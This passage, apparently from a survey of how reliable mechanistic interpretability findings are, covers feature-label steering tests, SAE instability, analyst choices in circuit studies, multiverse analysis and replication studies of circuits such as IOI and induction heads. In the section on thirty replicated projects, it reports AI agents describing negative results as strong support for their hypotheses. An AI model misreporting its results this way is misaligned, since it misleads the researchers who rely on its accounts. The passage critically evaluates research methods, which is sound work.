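If a label describes what a feature does in the model, it should help researchers choose which feature to change. Huang and colleagues tested this for OpenAI's neuron labels with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They copied the activations of selected neurons from a prompt about 2000 into this one and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their labels had about as much effect as the same number of random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had a much larger effect, so the layers did contain suitable neurons that were missed when choosing by label.

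A May 2026 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports a harder version of the test. Its features came from a transcoder, which is like an SAE but reproduces a model's computations instead of its activations. The researchers collected groups of three to five features that similar examples activated most strongly, where only one feature in each group steered the model on a given prompt. In one case, inhibiting a feature for naming the colour blue changed the answer from "blue" to "red", but inhibiting a similar feature, apparently about the numerical code for a colour, did not change the answer.

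Shi and colleagues then asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the model always put the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5. They give the results for ten groups. The last column shows each score as the right feature's average position in a group of five.

| Information given to the model | Score | Position out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 | 2.8 |
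| Examples and the words each feature promotes | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Examples and the later features each one affects | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All of these | 0.355 | 2.4 |
| None (guessing) | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Given the strongest examples, the model did barely better than guessing. It did better when given the later features that each candidate affected, but was still often wrong. The researchers deliberately chose features with similar examples, so the test is weak evidence of how often labels mislead in easier cases. With only ten groups, the differences between scores are also uncertain.

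AxBench, a larger benchmark from 2025, tests 500 concepts on two Gemma models and rates steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contain the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. Shi and colleagues report that SAE features scored 0.165, a simple direction computed from labelled examples 0.239, a light form of fine-tuning 0.543, and asking for the concept in the prompt 0.894. Methods trained on labelled examples also detected the concepts better than SAE features did.

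Part of the poor steering score came from the labels. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automatic labels using its own method for labelling and selecting features. SAE steering then performed about as well as LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning in the benchmark, but still worse than prompting. A low AxBench score is therefore evidence against an SAE and its labels together.

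Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features could beat ordinary probes at detecting a concept when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, some training labels were wrong, or the type of text changed. SAE-based probes did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. This counts against using SAEs to detect concepts that researchers can already name, but the study didn't test whether SAEs reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

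In at least one controlled case, feature labels helped to predict the effect of an intervention. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise professions on data where gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person read the descriptions of 67 features that influenced the classifier in Pythia-70M and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random features left it at 24%. In Gemma-2-2B, that group's accuracy rose from 18% to 50%. However, the study covers one dataset and did not compare the features with a direction trained to detect gender.

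### Real features in unstable dictionaries

Defenders of SAEs can accept that features differ between training runs and still maintain that the features are real. One argument is that the features that differ mostly matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

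Different runs may also describe the same information differently. A plane has no natural pair of axes, so two accurate descriptions of it can use different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run occupied much the same region of the activations as those from other runs.

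This argument supports claims about a region better than it supports labels for individual features. If two runs divide a plane differently, neither run's labels describe the only way to divide it. The region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the activation space, so the features from two runs could all lie within it and still differ a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

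They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a null model. Few of the features were stable across seeds, although the features' labels could still score well. Reappearance across seeds therefore seems to be a better test than a label score of whether a feature reflects something the model learned, but it does not test whether the label is accurate. A feature labelled "words beginning with S" could miss "short" in every run because the training objective encourages that error.

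Testing the defence requires intervening on more than one SAE. Researchers could take a labelled feature or group of features, find its match in an independently trained SAE, and make the same change in both. If the effects agree, including on new kinds of text, the SAEs have probably found the same thing even if the labels differ. If single features have different effects but the groups' effects agree, the group is the better unit to label. If the effects agree for neither features nor groups, the label describes one training run more than the model. The test would also need to correct for the thousands of features compared, since some would agree by chance.

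*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that two SAEs can behave similarly as a whole without having the same features, so similar overall behaviour would not be enough to show that features replicate. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark that has begun to compare individual features by ablating matched features from different runs and substituting one for the other.

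## Analyst choices: how much a result depends on settings

Analyst choices are defensible decisions about data, metric, method and threshold that can change a result. If a team tries several settings and publishes only the one that worked, a false claim has several chances to pass. Results can also depend on settings that nobody picks for a scientific reason. For example, retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new random seed changes many of its features.

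### How extra analyses produce false positives

Psychologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated the problem by obtaining evidence that a song changes people's age. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The data were real and the statistics standard, but the team had deliberately used undisclosed flexibility in its analysis.

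The arithmetic is the same as for competing teams. If a researcher runs k independent tests that each pass 5% of false claims, the chance that a false claim passes at least one is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This comes to 14% for three tests, 23% for five, 51% for 14 and 64% for 20.

Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, so the true figure is usually lower. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who measures two correlated outcomes and tests each one as well as their average. These three tests gave at least one false positive 9.5% of the time, about as often as two independent tests would. The researcher could also add participants after a first look at the results, adjust for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. Combining all these options raised the rate to 60.7%, about the same as for 18 independent tests.

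Researchers can choose settings that favour their result without being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues reviewed about 30 psychology articles and found that researchers discarded reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Any of these cut-offs can be justified, so a researcher can easily believe that the one that gives a significant result is the right one.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a single analysis can carry the same risk. They imagine a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths test depending on whether its questions are about health care or the military. A difference found only among men or only among women would fit the theory. The researcher sees the pattern among men and runs one test, but different data would have led to a different test. Gelman and Loken came to regret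 the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking", because researchers who know they ran only one analysis assume the criticism doesn't apply to them.

Even if an interpretability team scores a circuit only once, its choice of method can depend on the result. Suppose the team replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations and gets a good score. If the score had been poor, the team might reasonably have decided that averages were unsuitable and used activations from other prompts instead.

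Gelman and Loken add that multiple comparisons matter less when effects and samples are large. Interpretability researchers can often generate as many prompts as they need, so they have less reason than psychologists to worry about chance patterns in a small sample. But more prompts won't correct a flawed form of ablation, and a false explanation that fails under one form may pass under another.

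### The choices in a circuit study

| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Task | Treat all IOI prompts as one task, or separate them by the order of the names |
| Prompts | Which templates and names to use, and how many prompts |
| Corruption | Replace the repeated name, use three unrelated names, or add random noise |
| Ablation | Insert zeros, averages or activations from another prompt, for whole heads or single edges |
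| Metric | Logit difference, probability, accuracy, or distance from the model's full output |
| Threshold | How small an edge's effect must be before the search drops it |
| Size | Report the smallest circuit that passes, or a larger and more faithful one |
| Examples shown | Print typical prompts, random ones or the clearest ones |

Three options for each of these eight choices would give 6,561 versions of the same study.

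Results can depend even on how researchers define the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied existing search methods to prompts that mixed two tasks, which the model handled by different mechanisms. The methods returned one circuit that combined both mechanisms. A researcher who mistook the prompts for a single task could have described that circuit as one mechanism, and would not have detected the mistake from its faithfulness score. The paper proposes first grouping prompts that the model seems to process alike, then searching for a circuit in each group.

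### Changing one choice at a time

Activation patching usually needs a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways to corrupt a prompt, adding random noise to the key words' embeddings and replacing the words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Meng and colleagues had used noise when they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL to its MLPs. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they replaced words. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

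They also tried to rediscover the heads of the IOI circuit. They missed most of the Name Movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead. The choice of metric also affected the results. Replacing words had already reduced the probability of the right name to 3%, so a Negative Name Mover could lower it by at most three percentage points. Measuring probability therefore missed one of the two Negative Name Movers, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

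Every head Zhang and Nanda detected was in the published circuit, so the settings mainly affected how many heads they missed, which is the detection rate in the formula. Noise also seems to have disrupted the mechanism under study. On normal prompts, the Name Movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58, but with noise they divided their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible and measuring the logit difference.

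Scores for a finished circuit are just as sensitive to these settings. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same patching method. They then rescored the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had credited with 87% of the full model's performance. They varied whether they replaced whole heads or single edges, whether the replacements were averages or activations from other prompts, and whether they made replacements at every word or only where the explanation required it. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below zero to above 100%. The combination that Miller and colleagues thought best matched the original explanation had a median score well above 100%.

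The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

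Miller and colleagues argue that more than one of these methods can be right, because the form of ablation partly defines the task. In their example, a compiled network that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", one edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input of a given length. Replacing that edge's activation with zeros destroys the information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with an activation from another input of the same length changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. Both circuits are correct answers to slightly different questions. When the search and the answer key used the same form of ablation, all three search methods they tried recovered the key perfectly.

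In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how the choice of prompts affects the circuit found. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a measure of uncertainty. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. Across three language models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits shared 56% of their combined edges on average. The overlap was 79% with newly generated datasets and 80% with paraphrased prompts.

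Oddly, resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did. This may be partly because resampling omits about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so each search used fewer distinct prompts. The average for paraphrases also leaves out one of the three tasks.

Other settings had larger effects. On the task of choosing a later year, Méloux and colleagues changed how the method combined scores across prompts and which activations it inserted. The resulting circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, although each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts. Two circuits for the IOI task overlapped even less, but that result matters little because each gave a different answer from the full model on most prompts.

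Part of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP's faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. They warn that unstable results don't prove several circuits are equally valid, since better estimates or more prompts might remove some of the variation.

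### A multiverse of 15,840 analyses

Changing one setting at a time can't show how settings interact. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination and measures how much the result varies. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran one for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

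Mahale preregistered the study before running the main analysis. It combined seven search objectives, seven forms of ablation, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds, all taken from published work. Two of the ablation forms don't use corrupted prompts, so there were 18,480 distinct combinations. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

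A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short claim. The claim said whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it involved. Mahale measured disagreement by the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations of settings lead to different claims. If N combinations give a claim, and n꜀ of them give claim c, the flip rate is

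F = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose three analyses give the answer "early" and two give "late". Of the ten possible pairs of analyses, three agree on "early" and one agrees on "late". The other six disagree, so F is 60%. The formula gives the same result: 1 − (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4) = 0.6.

Comparing only analyses that made the same choice shows how much that choice contributes to the flip rate. Suppose two of the five analyses used one metric and both answered "early", while the other three used a second metric and answered "early", "late" and "late". Four pairs share a metric and two of those pairs disagree, so fixing the metric lowers the flip rate from 60% to 50%.

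| Pairs compared | Share with different claims |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same form of ablation | 70.1% |
| Same search objective | 70.2% |
| Same threshold | 70.7% |
| Same kind of corruption | 70.9% |
| Same prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Same seed | 73.1% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, with size removed from the claim | 27.1% |

With nine possible claims, the flip rate could not have been much higher than 89%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5%. Mahale's most lenient standard for filing a claim required 80% of combinations to produce it. Agreeing on a metric would reduce flips more than agreeing on any other setting, but most pairs of combinations would still produce different claims.

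The two most common claims come largely from circuits of very different sizes, although Mahale describes them as contradictory. They would be contradictory if two companies filed them about the same model. All 2,692 combinations that selected a circuit of 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the "early, distributed" claim, and they account for 87% of its cases. A "sparse" claim can come only from a circuit with few components. A small circuit in the late layers could be part of a large one that lies mostly in the early layers, in which case neither claim would be wrong about its own circuit.

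The figure of 27.1% is therefore better evidence of real disagreement about where the behaviour comes from. But it is an average over circuits that behave very differently:

| Edges in the circuit | Combinations | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 34–58% | 64–73% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 or 2,000 | 692 | 51–57% | 0% |
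| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

Among circuits with fewer than 5,000 edges, between a third and nearly three fifths of same-sized pairs led to different claims. The average across all sizes is lower because pairs of the largest circuits never differed.

Averaged over pairs of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the searches pick up something about the model. The discovered circuits had a lower flip rate only at sizes up to 200 edges. A low flip rate is not evidence that a claim is true, because random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every component and so always produce the same claim, although they contain no information about the task.

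Mahale studied one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m was preregistered but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026. The threshold rule rejected 52.3% of the combinations. It rejected 0.3% of those scored by comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, and 78% of those scored by sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, about half of the surviving claims were scored by comprehensiveness, instead of the planned quarter. A more even mix could have given a different flip rate.

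The flip rate also gives every combination of settings equal weight. Each setting came from published work, but careful researchers might still reject some of the combinations. If some are clearly worse, 73.2% is a poor estimate of how often two careful researchers would disagree. Mahale points out that the software also lacked some defensible methods that could have added to the disagreement.

### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

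If different circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues argued for a copying task, the flip rate might only reflect which version the search happened to pick. In Mahale's study, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges, but the circuits could still have been doing the same thing. Mahale therefore compared their answers prompt by prompt, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

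On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Much of that agreement could be coincidence. If two circuits are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 49% of prompts and both wrong on 9%, so they will agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. If the two circuits in the example agreed on 79% of prompts, kappa would be (0.79 − 0.58)/0.42, or 0.5. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which prompts one gets right would barely help to predict which ones another gets right. It would help more if the circuits were interchangeable.

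Poor accuracy can't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including those where accuracy reached 95%. It could contribute at one end of the size range, where these circuits were right only 51% of the time. That is close to guessing if the choice is between two names, and guesses would give a kappa near zero.

A more serious doubt is whether both circuits were tested on the same prompts, since kappa is meaningful only if they were. In Mahale's design, the random seed determines which prompts the analysis samples, and the paper does not report whether circuits from different seeds were tested on a common set. If they were not, even identical circuits could have a kappa near zero. The result is strong evidence against the claim that the circuits are interchangeable only if the prompts matched.

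Raw agreement is also weak evidence that circuits are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model, but circuits that accurate would agree about as often even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their case depends more on the swaps of edges and activations between frequency bands. They also varied the prompts, not the search method, so their circuits could be interchangeable even if Mahale's are not.

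### When analyst choices become bias

When a team chooses which analysis to report after seeing the results, it increases u, the bias term in Ioannidis's formula. Suppose again that 200 claims are true and 800 are false, and that a circuit-only run passes 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. A team can run this test with three forms of ablation, and we assume for simplicity that the errors of the three versions are independent.

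| What the team does | True claims accepted (of 200) | False claims accepted (of 800) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one form, chosen in advance | 160 | 160 | 0.50 |
| Runs all three and reports any pass | 198 | 390 | 0.34 |
| Runs all three and requires every one to pass | 102 | 6 | 0.94 |

Reporting any pass turns 230 of the 640 correctly rejected false claims into positives, so u is 0.36 for false claims. It also makes positives of 38 of the 40 true claims that the single test missed, so u is 0.96 for true ones. Ioannidis's formula uses the same u for both, and a value of 0.36 would give a PPV of 0.31, which is slightly too low. The three runs would share a model and often the same prompts, so their errors would overlap, and both reporting rules would usually change PPV by less than in the table.

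The test is equally sensitive to the form of ablation in all three rows. PPV differs because the teams follow different rules for reporting. Sensitivity to settings therefore gives researchers an opportunity for bias, but it isn't evidence that they have used it. Mahale reported every combination that produced a claim, so the 73.2% flip rate doesn't measure how often other teams select their results.

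Results can also differ between settings for reasons unrelated to bias. Ablation with zeros and ablation with averages may correctly identify different circuits, as in the network that counts "x" tokens. Or one setting may be worse, as random noise seems to be for activation patching. But a team that ran only one analysis still can't assume that u is zero, since it might have chosen another analysis if the data had looked different.

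To estimate u, one would need to know which analyses teams ran but did not report. Without such records, one could check whether published scores tend to fall at the favorable end of the range that other defensible settings give. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before converting them to a percentage, and at least this choice gave a lower score than the alternative. This is modest evidence against selective reporting in that paper, but an estimate for the field would require the same comparison across many papers.

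## How published explanations have fared when retested

A result that depends on its settings may still be right, and retesting it is the direct way to find out. Researchers have retested only a small number of mechanistic claims, most of them famous. In a few studies, they put several claims through the same tests.

### Six circuits and three strict tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

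- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. It fails if it reliably does better on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining parts should have no relation to the full model's performance on the same prompts. If the two still vary together, part of the mechanism must lie outside the circuit.
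- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To decide how large an effect counts, the team added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change. They did this at least 1,000 times per circuit. An edge counted as unnecessary if its removal reliably failed to beat 90% of these changes.

They applied the tests to two compiled networks, whose circuits they knew, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers.

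| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Reverse a sequence | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Compiled | Give the fraction of tokens that are "x" | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Give the next variable name in a Python function's documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
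| IOI | Name the indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Together, the four discovered circuits passed three of their 12 tests. The compiled circuits passed all six of theirs, so the tests can be passed, although compiled networks are unusually tidy. The induction and docstring circuits did better than the two from GPT-2 small, possibly because they come from very small transformers.

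The equivalence test counts how often a circuit does better or worse than the model but ignores by how much, so failing it is less damaging than it sounds. A circuit that does very slightly worse than the model on every prompt will fail, while one that is far too confident on half the prompts and far too hesitant on the rest will pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also ambiguous, because it means only that Shi and colleagues found no reliable discrepancy, and they did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

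The discovered circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more harm than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, this still held for every circuit except the docstring circuit.

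The removal scores are hard to interpret. For the IOI and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that a circuit cannot be judged by removal damage alone. They could also delete about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits therefore contain parts that matter, but neither is the exact and smallest set of parts behind its behaviour.

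### Thirty projects and their code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked 30 interpretability projects by running their code. Human researchers wrote ten of the projects, and AI agents produced the other 20. Ten of the AI projects replicated established papers, and ten addressed open questions, such as which circuit handles sarcasm. The team built an AI evaluator that worked through a checklist for each project, reran the experiments and tested the findings on new models or data.

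More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the evidence did not support or code that departed from the plan. The scoring rule raised these figures, because the evaluator checked each project three times and an item failed if any of the three runs failed it. For example, if a flawless project has ten items and each run has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each item, the project has a 45% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.98³⁰).

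But many of the failures are real. Three of the paper's authors checked the projects by hand and agreed with the evaluator on more than 80% of items. The evaluator detected 67 of the 87 failures they had found, and 51 that they had missed.

Whether a project's code runs does not establish whether its explanation is true. Typical problems were missing packages and arrays of the wrong shape. One human-written project contained a notebook that would not open because of an unclosed bracket, and another lacked the scripts for its robustness tests. Neither fault affects the mechanism inside the network, so the explanations in both projects may be correct.

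Failures this common could not separate true claims from false ones very well. Suppose half the projects reached true conclusions and 90% of all projects had a failure. Even if every project with a false conclusion had one, 80% of those with true conclusions must have had one too. Finding a failure would then lower the probability that a project's conclusion is true only from 50% to 44%.

Some of the failures do bear on whether the claims are true. An AI agent replicating the IOI work wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. Both reported a negative result as a positive one, and the bias term u measures how often this happens among would-be negative results. Bai and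 colleagues found insufficient justification in 23.3% of the projects. That figure is not an estimate of u, because it is not limited to would-be negative results and because two thirds of the projects came from AI agents.

### Whether circuits help to change a model

If a circuit contains the parts of a model that matter for a task, it should help engineers decide which parts to keep, protect or train. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CircuitKIT, compared circuits with simpler ways of choosing them.

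In one pruning test, researchers removed 30% of the attention heads and MLPs from a three-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy when they used a circuit method called IBCircuit to select what to remove. It kept 86.6% with EAP, but only 57.1% with EAP-IG and 50.2% with CD-T, about the same as with random choice (51.9%). A standard method that estimates each part's effect on the model's errors did best, at 102.7%.

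Faithfulness did not reliably predict which circuits would be useful for pruning. Across ten ways of selecting a circuit, the correlation between faithfulness under activation patching and accuracy retained after pruning was −0.78 (p = 0.010), so the more faithful selections generally retained less accuracy. This result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and the correlation changed sign on other tasks.

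The other two comparisons gave different results again. In quantization, which stores some weights less precisely to save memory, faithfulness under patching was almost unrelated to retained accuracy, but faithfulness under ablation correlated with it at 0.73. In fine-tuning, the team compared training only the 30% of parameters that a circuit ranked highest with training a random 30%. The average difference in accuracy across 16 combinations of method and model was −0.001.

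These tests measure whether a circuit is useful more than whether it is true. A circuit can describe a behaviour correctly and still be a poor guide to which components can be removed, because pruning also damages everything else the model needs to answer a question. The circuits were also large. In a smaller Llama model, the same 30% setting kept 371 of 528 components, and a claim that 70% of a network is involved in a task does little to explain the mechanism.

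One of the team's examples counts against the claim that a set of parts is sufficient to produce a behaviour. A circuit for refusing harmful requests in a Qwen model recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour when the team patched the parts outside it, but when they set those parts to zero, the output favoured complying over refusing.

### A proposed scale for mechanistic claims

*Verdicts*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity website, proposes a scale for comparing how well researchers have established different explanations. The page names no author, so readers can judge the scale only by its reasoning, but it states its requirements clearly. Each tier adds requirements to those of the tiers before it.

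| Tier | Main evidence added | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and a measurement | An SAE feature that seems to stand for nouns |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the parts changes the behaviour more than removing random ones | The IOI circuit, as first evaluated |
| Mechanistically supported | The parts are sufficient, the effect is specific to the behaviour, and the result repeats | The greater-than circuit |
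| Triangulated | Methods with different weaknesses agree | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| Validated within scope | The account is complete and has made a new numerical prediction that came true | Modular addition in a one-layer network |

A claim can also receive a verdict outside the scale. It is disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it, and underdetermined if a rival explanation fits the evidence equally well. *Verdicts* calls the docstring circuit underdetermined because the network might track which variable belongs where or might just copy from a fixed distance, and nobody had run the prompts that would distinguish the two.

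The weakest kind of evidence sets the tier, so a strong intervention result cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. The rule is sensible, but some placements are questionable. The greater-than circuit sits a tier above the IOI circuit, although both failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. The higher tier requires sufficiency only within a stated tolerance, so the placement is defensible but open to disagreement.

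### Induction heads and the IOI circuit

Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022, specifying both the parts and the algorithm. If a text contains "Dursley" and later "Durs", a head in an earlier layer has marked "ley" as the token that followed "Durs". The induction head finds that mark and copies "ley" to the output.

The induction-head explanation has held up better than most. Beyond the tests already described, *Verdicts* lists evidence from attention patterns, the weights connecting the two heads, the sudden appearance of induction heads during training, searches in other models, and ablations. Each of these methods could be wrong, but not all for the same reason. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in five Pythia models also shared most of this two-head route.

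Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most of large language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, so this broader hypothesis is less well established than the narrower claim about copying.

The IOI circuit has had the most retests, with more mixed results. Its heads matter to the model's performance on the task, and searches on new prompts find them again. But the circuit's score depends on the type of ablation used, and the three-step algorithm wrongly implies that the model should fail when both names are repeated.

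Seth and colleagues also searched for IOI circuits in six families of models. Every circuit recovered at least 91% of the behaviour under patching. When the parts outside the circuit were set to zero, the circuits recovered between 24% and 100%. This is evidence that one search method works in many models, but the team did not check whether heads in those models play the roles that Wang and colleagues described.

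### Two ways to add around a circle

Nanda and colleagues (2023) explained how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their network used 113 positions instead of 12. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing of the numbers, and it uses several circles with different spacings. It then combines the two inputs with identities such as

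cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the angle of the sum, and the network assigns the highest logit to the number at that angle. *Verdicts* places this explanation in its top tier because it accounts for every weight matrix and its claim covers only one small network and one task.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained other networks on modular addition and found that some used a different algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' version the clock and the new one the pizza. A network that uses the pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which is

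cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies in the direction of 1, which is opposite 7 but also doubles to 2, so the network has to give the same answer for opposite directions.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. When two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, like 3 and 9 on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so the network must rely on circles with other spacings. This gives a way to tell the algorithms apart, because a pizza network should be less confident when its inputs are nearly opposite, while a clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance between them.

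Small changes to the training settings or the starting weights could determine which of two algorithms a network learned, though some networks ran both in parallel and others did something more complicated. The original explanation still holds for the original network, but it would be false as a general claim about how networks do modular addition. Both algorithms place numbers on circles, so a vaguer claim about circles holds for either one.

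### A dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in turn has the same effect as doing a single operation from the set. The ways to shuffle five cards also form a group. A network can learn to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that networks trained on such tasks turn each operation into a matrix, multiply the matrices and read the answer from the product. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the networks instead use cosets, or batches of related operations. For example, all the shuffles that move the top card to third place are one coset. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to fifth, the combined shuffle must move the top card to fifth. Enough facts like this identify the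 combined shuffle.

Both papers passed peer review, but their conclusions conflicted. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) reports that a third paper, in 2025, brought the two accounts into one framework. That 2025 paper found that each account was partly right, but that the two could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

Two careful teams may have reached different explanations because the explanations overlap mathematically. A shuffle can be represented by a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones that records where each card goes, which is the same information the batches contain. Evidence that a network tracks where the cards go would therefore fit either account, and more of it would not have settled the dispute. Lan and colleagues see the dispute as a reason to keep reviewing papers after publication, because peer review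 of each paper separately had not exposed the problem.

### Neurons that seemed to mix concepts

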